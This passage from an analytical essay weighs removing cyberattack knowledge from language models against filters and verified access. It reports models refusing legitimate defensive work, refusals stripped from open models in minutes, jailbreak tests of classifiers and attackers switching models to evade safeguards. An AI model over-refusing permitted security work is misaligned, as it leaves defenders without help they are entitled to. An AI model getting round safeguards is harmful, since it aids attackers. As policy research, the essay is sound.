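The new model learns only from the old model's outputs. Knowledge that the old model has but suppresses isn't passed on, so there is none to recover from the new model. Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean supports this idea, because the new model that began with random weights had no head start in learning the language.

The evidence comes from small models, and neither Korean nor arithmetic is entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge the way attack techniques are with programming. The first step also has to work well, because the new model can learn any attack knowledge that the altered model still reveals in its ordinary answers. Even perfect distillation would only achieve what perfect data filtering does.

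The main cost is training a new model to learn everything the old one knew except the unwanted subject. Few developers would do this just to make unlearning last. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and a developer already planning to do so could unlearn the subject first for little extra money.

### Who could relearn the knowledge

Doshi and Stickland's fine-tuning on web text took about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip, a type that people can rent by the hour. Almost anyone could therefore afford to do the same to a model of that size.

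Lack of skill might stop a novice from using fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge. Somebody who can't write simple malware probably doesn't know how to fine-tune a language model either, and may not realise that it would help. But fine-tuning is an ordinary programming task with many legitimate uses, so a coding assistant may be able to guide a beginner through it, even if its own knowledge of attack techniques has been removed.

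Size is a bigger obstacle. The models in these tests had seven or eight billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Even at one byte per weight, just loading it for training would fill the memory of 35 chips of the kind Doshi and Stickland used. Fine-tuning it would take an organisation or a well-funded team, and nobody in these studies tried to restore removed knowledge in a model anywhere near that large.

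But a novice doesn't have to do any of this if someone else does it and shares the model. Suppose a specialist spends eight hours restoring the removed knowledge to an open-weight model, and 2,000 people download the result. The specialist has then spent about 14 seconds per user. A legal demand to remove one copy from a website would not affect the other copies.

People can share a successful prompt as easily as a restored open-weight model. A developer that keeps its weights private can block the prompt once it hears about it, or retrain the model to resist it, but developers can't undo the restoration in copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

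Someone who has the weights of one of the very largest models may still be unable to run it. A novice with a laptop can run a restored model with eight billion weights, but would need somebody else to run one with 2.8 trillion as a service. The authorities could pursue the company or criminal group providing that service. They couldn't stop the novice from running the small model, although it would also be much less help with writing malware.

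## What removal costs defenders and ordinary programmers

Security teams are less free than criminals to run a model from an unknown source that has had the removed knowledge restored, so removal could hinder them even if attackers soon get around it. How much it hinders them depends on how often defensive work needs the same knowledge as an attack.

### Where defenders use attack knowledge

| Job | What the defender does | Attack knowledge it needs |
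|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | Works out what a malicious program has done to a computer | How malware hides and how it sends data out |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Searches code for vulnerabilities and repairs the worst first | What an attacker could gain from each flaw |
| Writing detection rules | Specifies which activity should raise an alarm | What traces an attack leaves |
| Authorised testing | Breaks into a system with the owner's permission | Nearly everything an attacker needs |
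| Teaching | Shows programmers which mistakes to avoid | Why those mistakes are dangerous |

Security courses teach beginners about a mistake called SQL injection. For example, the programmer of a shopping website might build each product search command by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. The database can't distinguish the programmer's text from the visitor's, so a visitor who types database instructions may be able to make it reveal other people's records. The usual repair is to send the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

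If a developer removes the explanation from a model but leaves the repair, the model may still recommend sending the text separately, because ordinary programming guides do. But it couldn't explain why this change matters more than the other suggestions on its list. If the programmer tries a weaker repair, such as deleting certain punctuation marks, the model may not warn that an attacker could still attack without them. It may also miss the same mistake in a program that builds commands for the operating system. It would give little help to a security team checking the website's records for signs that someone has already abused the flaw.

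### Computer security scores after RMU

MMLU, the general-knowledge test, includes questions on computer security and on college computer science. Li and colleagues report both for the three models they altered with RMU:

| Model | Computer security | Share of lead over guessing lost | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65% → 45% | 50% | 50% → 49% |
| Yi-34B | 84% → 46% | 64% | 63% → 57% |
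| Mixtral-8x7B | 80% → 58% | 40% | 64% → 67% |

Each subject has only 100 questions, so the changes in computer science scores could be due to chance, but the drops in computer security scores are too large for that. The same models lost about 80% of their margin above random guessing on WMDP-Cyber. RMU therefore removed a larger share of attack knowledge than of ordinary security knowledge, but it also removed roughly half of the ordinary security knowledge.

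One cause was using Wikipedia as the retain set, and the forget set may have been another. Li and colleagues gathered the forget set with search terms that included "fuzzing" (feeding a program malformed input until it crashes) and "dynamic analysis" (running a program to see what it does). Software companies use fuzzing to find their own flaws before anyone else does, and analysts use dynamic analysis to study malware.

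The test has the same problem. Of its 1,987 questions, 881 involve reading compiled code, source code or network traffic. A model that could only guess at these would score well on removal but would probably be a poor malware analyst.

### Boundary knowledge

Diamant and colleagues call safe knowledge "boundary knowledge" when it lies close to what a developer wants to remove. They measure it with their 100 safe cyber questions, four on each of 25 topics from WMDP-Cyber. The questions cover much of what a defender needs to know, such as how vulnerabilities work, where network protocols are weak and how to detect attacks. They leave out working exploits and specific targets.

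Llama-3-8B answered 97% of these questions correctly before unlearning, and Zephyr-7B answered 96%. We can compare the damage with the amount of attack knowledge removed by working out how much of its lead over guessing each model lost on each test:

| Model and method | Score on safe questions after unlearning | Share of safe knowledge lost | Share of attack knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25% | 100% | 92% |
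| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 38% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 77% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 35% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 57% | 56% | 86% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 46% | 70% | 68% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 35% | 86% | 74% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 30% | 93% | 100% |

On Zephyr-7B, the methods removed different amounts of knowledge, but each removed about as much safe knowledge as attack knowledge. One of them, OrthoGrad, was more selective on Llama-3-8B, where it removed most of the attack knowledge and kept nearly half of the safe knowledge.

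Most of this damage does not show up on general tests. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about one point on MMLU and by 50 points on the safe questions. A developer who checked only MMLU would conclude that removal had done almost no damage.

The real loss may be smaller than the scores on the safe questions suggest, though. Diamant and colleagues asked for expert-level questions, yet two small models got almost all of them right, so either the questions are easier than intended or the answers can be guessed from their wording. If the answers can be guessed, part of the drop in scores would come from the model getting worse at multiple-choice tests.

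Some of the safe knowledge may also be hidden rather than gone. In the biology version of the test, Zephyr-7B scored 28% after ELM but 93% when the prompt began with other safe questions and their answers. Defenders could add such examples to their prompts, but so could attackers, because the examples also brought back some of the dangerous knowledge.

### Effects on programming

Neither study reports a separate score for writing code. The conversation test that Li and colleagues used includes some programming tasks, but they give only the overall result, which fell by at most 0.23 points (from 7.33 to 7.10, for Zephyr-7B).

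The evidence on current models comes from their developers. Moonshot and Anthropic tried to limit cyber skills while training Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, respectively, and both still reported strong programming results. To find out whether the limits reduced programming ability, and by how much, we would need the programming score of the same model trained without them.

Even that comparison could miss the most important loss, because programming tests mainly check whether code works, and working code can still be open to attack. For example, programmers might ask a model to check a million programs, of which 1% contain a serious vulnerability. If the model catches 90% of these, it misses 1,000. If removal cuts the rate to 80%, it misses 2,000, while its answers about the other 990,000 programs stay the same. Testers would have to check specifically whether the model misses vulnerabilities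 in code it reviews and whether the code it writes contains them.

### Can a developer separate finding a flaw from exploiting it?

Developers could do less damage by removing only offensive skills. Li and colleagues tried to do this by writing questions mainly about offensive knowledge, and Tencent tried it with Hy4's training data. The results for Opus 5, which finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but exploits them less well, show that a model can be much better at one than the other. It doesn't follow that a developer can remove one and leave the other intact, because the work of attackers and defenders overlaps for most of the way:

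1. Spot code that looks unsafe.
2. Check whether an outsider could reach it.
3. Write a small program, called a proof of concept, that makes the flaw show itself.
4. Repair the flaw and run the proof of concept again to check that it now fails.
5. Turn the flaw into something useful to an attacker, such as control of the computer.

Defenders usually need the first four steps, while attackers need the first three and the fifth. Without the third step, a security team can't easily tell real flaws from false alarms like the ones Mythos Preview raised about curl. Some defenders also need the fifth step, because a system's owner may not pay for an expensive repair until someone shows how much damage the flaw could do.

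So the most natural place to draw the line is between the third step and the fifth, but companies have drawn it elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic's filters let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but block it from searching finished programs, testing systems by breaking into them, or writing exploits. Presumably this is because people who have the source code are more likely to own the program. But anyone can read open-source code, and a hospital usually has only the finished version of software it bought. Malware analysts also rarely have the source code of what they study.

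In an example from OpenAI, the default version of GPT-5.5 declines to write a proof of concept for a known flaw. It may instead offer detection rules or a program that checks which version of the software is installed. The version check helps a team find out whether it has the affected version, but not whether its settings expose the flaw or its repair has worked.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that bans on whole topics restrict legitimate defenders too much. It proposes judging each request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically difficult it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. A developer could build a filter that weighs these factors for every request, but a developer who removes knowledge from the model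 has to decide once for all users and all requests.

### Defenders' complaints about blocked work

The best measurements of how safeguards obstruct defenders concern refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

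The models refused requests for help making systems harder to attack (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%) most often, but refused none about reading system logs. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. Students who said they were authorised to do the work were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Removing these claims from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%, so a tendency to mention authorisation when asking for riskier things doesn't fully explain the difference.

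The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so current refusal rates may be quite different. The study also did not directly measure the effects of removing knowledge. In principle, removal might suit these students better, since a model that had lost only attack techniques would not need to refuse a request about protecting a server. But the methods tested so far would probably also remove some of the knowledge needed to answer. Rewording the request, which a student can try after a refusal, would not bring that knowledge back.

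Working professionals also complain about this. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models give attackers what they want while "the rest of us" get stonewalling, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He was disputing Anthropic's account of an attack that used Claude, and offered no measurements. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has an interest in the matter, because it was announcing that it had obtained such permission.

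### Access for verified defenders

Supporters of removal reply that approved defenders can use the original model, as Li and colleagues propose. This would be fairly easy with unlearning, because the original already exists, but a developer who filtered the training data would normally have to train a second model.

Anthropic's scheme shows how the checks can work, although it loosens the filters on a model instead of supplying a different one. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it has three tiers:

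| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, writing detection rules, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

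Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they have certain security controls. Applicants for Red Team Access must also supply evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to check for misuse. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

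Anthropic tested the tiers on Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, making five attempts at each of ten multistage attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for users outside the programme. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. That 68% success rate is almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model without safeguards.

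The filters can therefore stop most attacks of this kind while giving different users different permissions. But the test included only attacks, so it doesn't show how much defensive work the filters allow. Anthropic warns approved users that the filters may still block some permitted tasks.

Defenders have a lot to gain from access to models with cyberattack knowledge. Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. The total comes from Anthropic's survey of some of the partners, and ETV Bharat reports that they classified their findings in different ways. We also don't know how many they would have found with the same effort and a weaker model.

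### Whom verified access leaves out

Freelance testers can't get Red Team Access, because individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. Without recognised accreditation or similar proof, a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work to qualify. Companies can't yet use the programme for products that let customers prompt the model directly. People on Claude's free plan can't apply at all, which excludes many students, and a beginner who pays may have no security work to describe in the application.

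Approved users can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic temporarily took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them.

The largest group affected is ordinary programmers, most of whom would never think of applying to a security programme. Anthropic says they don't need to apply, since its generally available models can review code and repair known problems. Those models can do this because they still have the knowledge, and the filters block only some uses of it. If Anthropic gave the public an unlearned model instead, programmers would get weaker advice about vulnerabilities and might not notice that it was weaker.

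Verified access is hardest to combine with open weights. A developer could publish the altered model and run the original on its own servers for verified users, but some organisations choose open-weight models because they can't send their code or their patients' records to another company. These organisations would need the original weights, and a single leaked copy would give attackers the original model.

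## What removal would change for a novice attacker

Removing knowledge of attack techniques makes a model less useful to defenders, whether or not it stops any attackers. Supporters expect much of the benefit to come from stopping novices, so we need to know what stops novices now and whether removal would add a further obstacle.

An attacker who wants to infect a computer has to choose a technique, write working code, get it onto the computer and keep security software from blocking it. Removing knowledge of attack techniques from a language model could make it harder to choose a technique and avoid detection. It would do less to stop someone from writing working code, and hardly anything to stop an attacker from getting in with a stolen password.

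Writing the code may not be the hardest part of an attack. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on 405 malware samples that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had linked to AI. Only 12, or 3%, had reached computers in real use. This suggests that many people who get a model to write malware never manage to infect anybody, though the actual failure rate may be below 97%, because some samples may have been experiments and no company can see every infected computer.

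### What trials have found

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for UK AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 157 people of differing skill attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

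The challenges included three complete attacks, each made up of a series of questions. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI. But the difference in speed and most of the differences in completion rates could have been due to chance.

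AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think it came from a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Removing knowledge of attack techniques might not reduce this uplift much, since a model can teach somebody to use a command line and encourage them to keep going without knowing anything about attacks.

The trial also gives a rough upper limit on what removal could have achieved with those models. If the estimate of 18 percentage points is right, taking the models away would have stopped 18 of every 100 novices on the easiest attack. Removing only some of the models' knowledge would presumably have stopped fewer.

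Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. So refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the people using AI, but asking again often worked. If a model really lacks a technique, asking again is less likely to help.

These results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cyberattacks in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

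I think this supports the case for removal more than the original trial does. A person who contributes only the goal depends completely on what the model knows or can work out. But an agent can also try something, read the error message and try again, so it might work around a missing technique. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen. No novices took part, and nobody was defending the target systems.

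No published trial seems to have compared novices using the same model with and without removing its knowledge of cyberattack techniques. Researchers could start with RAND's challenges, since running the model on all of them costs little. Persuading a developer to supply both versions would be harder. Researchers would also have to add tasks about writing malware, because RAND's challenges were mostly about breaking into systems.

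### What models have supplied to attackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of these people were therefore getting code from the model, although use for operations inside networks grew over the year.

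Not all the accounts belonged to novices, but unskilled users also seem to have got a lot of help. Guru and colleagues scored each account on how much risk the model's help created, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between the user's technical skill and the rest of the score. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in the rest of the score. This figure is only a rough guide, because Claude itself graded the users' skill and the sample includes only users Anthropic caught.

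SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attack in June that the security company Huntress investigated. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, then ran a script, apparently written by a model, that listed the network's users and computers. The script's title included the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had failed and the attacker had asked the model to fix them. We don't know how skilled the attacker was, but removing knowledge of attack techniques from the model would probably have made little difference, because network administrators write such scripts too.

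In other cases, the model acted for the attacker. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that four hacking groups used versions of Claude and DeepSeek to run largely automated attacks between May and August 2026. Two of the groups had relatively little expertise but still broke into several targets. They exploited common, fixable weaknesses and needed no new techniques.

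CrowdStrike's better-known finding about DeepSeek, from October, concerns a knowledgeable attacker rather than a novice. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a China-linked group attacked more than 200 organisations with ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that the attacks hit at least 14 countries over 11 days. The agents acted largely by themselves, but a human operator directed them. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the operator told them to write code for controlling web servers and to extract administrators' passwords. An operator who could give those instructions already knew a good deal about attacks and mainly gained speed.

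ARTEX matters for novices because other people can use it. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, but doesn't give the person's skill level. WOKV's *What is ARTEX* cites the FBI as saying the attackers stole 67,000 people's personal information. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that with tools like this "you only need the intent to be successful".

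That claim is too strong. In another ARTEX attack, Microsoft counted more than 111,000 login attempts in one day and saw none succeed. Cybersecurity Dive describes an attacker who had DeepSeek run a campaign on its own but eventually went back to working by hand. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these attacks.

In all of these cases, the model did more than supply facts. Novices may well ask for explanations too, but explanations leave no trace in the malware for investigators to find. If novices increasingly hand the whole attack to an agent, removing knowledge will reduce misuse only if it makes the agent fail.

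The program around the model can also supply the knowledge removed from the model. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who stored attack procedures as instructions and reused them across campaigns. An expert could write such instructions once, and a novice's model could read them even if the novice didn't understand them.

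### Where else a novice could turn

A novice who can't get help from a model after removal can still use a search engine. Lindsay Kaye, who analyses malware for HUMAN Security, says in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that she still finds example code from the internet in malware, sometimes with the placeholder names left in. She can't always tell whether a person or a model copied it.

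Criminals also supply each other with finished tools. One ransomware group maintains software that its partners can use to switch off a victim's security programs. But antivirus programs are updated to recognise ready-made tools. The script in the Huntress case was a one-off, so traditional antivirus software had no record of it. A novice who has to go back to an old tool may therefore get caught more often, so removal could help even if it didn't stop the attempt.

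The easiest substitute is another model. The operator with the reusable instructions had connected more than ten of them. ARTEX can work with models from several companies, so its users may be able to switch by changing a setting. The groups in NDTV's report switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards, and nearly always used older versions, partly because these cost less. Removing knowledge from new models wouldn't affect attackers who are content with older ones.

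Many available models no longer refuse anything. In May 2026, the Financial Times used a free program to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which carries the story, also reports that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card information. The program's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. One person can download many models, though, and for reasons unrelated to malware. Even so, a novice doesn't need to know how to strip refusals, because altered models are already available to download.

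Removing knowledge of attack techniques from a model would make it less useful to a novice, even with its refusals disabled. But this helps only if the novice can't find another model that still has the knowledge and has had its refusals disabled.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but the institute treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

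Opus 4.6 is one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, so GLM-5.2 could probably solve many of them too. Price wouldn't stop a novice from using it. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The estimate doesn't cover how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than earlier models were. Removal could matter most by delaying that point. If the developers of the leading open-weight models all left out attack material, as Moonshot did to some extent with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best unaltered open model might stay near its present level for some time. Novices would still have the current models but might wait longer for better ones.

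### How many attackers would removal stop?

Imagine 100 novices who would each succeed in writing working malware if nobody removed anything. Suppose that 60 of them rely on a model whose developer then removes its attack knowledge. Removal defeats 30% of these, and half of the people it defeats switch successfully to another source:

attackers stopped = 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 9

So removal defeats 18 people and stops 9. All of these numbers are invented, so it is worth seeing what happens when we move each of them by 20 percentage points and leave the others alone:

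| What we change | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use the altered model (60%) | 6 stopped | 12 stopped |
| Share of those users whom removal defeats (30%) | 3 stopped | 15 stopped |
| Share of the defeated who switch (50%) | 12.6 stopped | 5.4 stopped |

The share whom removal defeats matters most in this example because it starts lowest, so a 20-point change is proportionally largest there. Removal stops 28 people if all three figures move in its favour, and about one if they all move against it.

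But the true values may be very different, and the evidence on substitution suggests that the share of defeated novices who switch to another source could be very high. If it is 95%, removal stops fewer than one person in 100. Even perfect removal, which would defeat all 60 users of the altered model, would stop only 3. A developer acting alone would then gain little from better unlearning, and might do more good by persuading its rivals to remove the same knowledge.

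The calculation also assumes that the people whom removal defeats are typical of the 60, but they are probably the least skilled. They may therefore be the least able to find a stripped model or recognise a good one, which would favour removal. Tools like ARTEX have the opposite effect, because they make it easy for unskilled people to change models.

### How removal compares with filters

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also use filters to stop novices. The Hacker News describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic calls classifiers. They check for signs of an attack at any stage, including scouting a network, moving through it, and writing exploits. If a request triggers one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.

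Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks in Anthropic's own test, in which nobody tried to get around the filters. An outside partner sent it harmful requests one at a time, using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a single method that would defeat the filters in general. They found none, although UK AISI made some progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic admits it probably can't prevent such methods altogether.

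Nobody has reported results this strong for removal, which left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its skill at exploiting flaws. Other users also lose less with the filters than with removal. Anthropic says the filters switch to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions, and it can loosen them for verified defenders.

On a model with filters, removal would mainly help with the requests that the filters miss. Suppose the filters block 98 of every 100 malware requests, and removal defeats 30% of any that get through. Then 1.4 requests in 100 succeed with both safeguards, compared with 2 with filters alone and 70 with removal alone. The benefit also depends on how people get past the filters. Removal can hinder a novice who disguises a request for an attack technique, because the model still has to know the technique, but a novice who splits the work into innocent-looking programming tasks may get all the help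 they need from a model that has lost only attack knowledge.

Removal would matter more if somebody stole the weights. A thief could run the model without its filters, but would still have to restore any knowledge the developer had removed. Someone able to steal a leading model's weights is unlikely to be a novice, but could give novices a copy.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that leaving dangerous material out of training could also make a model "naive", so that it fails to detect malicious use. A filter could make up for this on a hosted model. The problem would matter less than it seems on an open-weight model, because people can strip out the refusals anyway.

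Developers who release a model's weights can't rely on filters. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that taking attack material out of training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" for such models, though not a perfect one. In the example above, removal stopped less than one extra request in 100 on the filtered model, but it would stop 30 in 100 on a downloadable model, at least until somebody restored the knowledge and shared the result.
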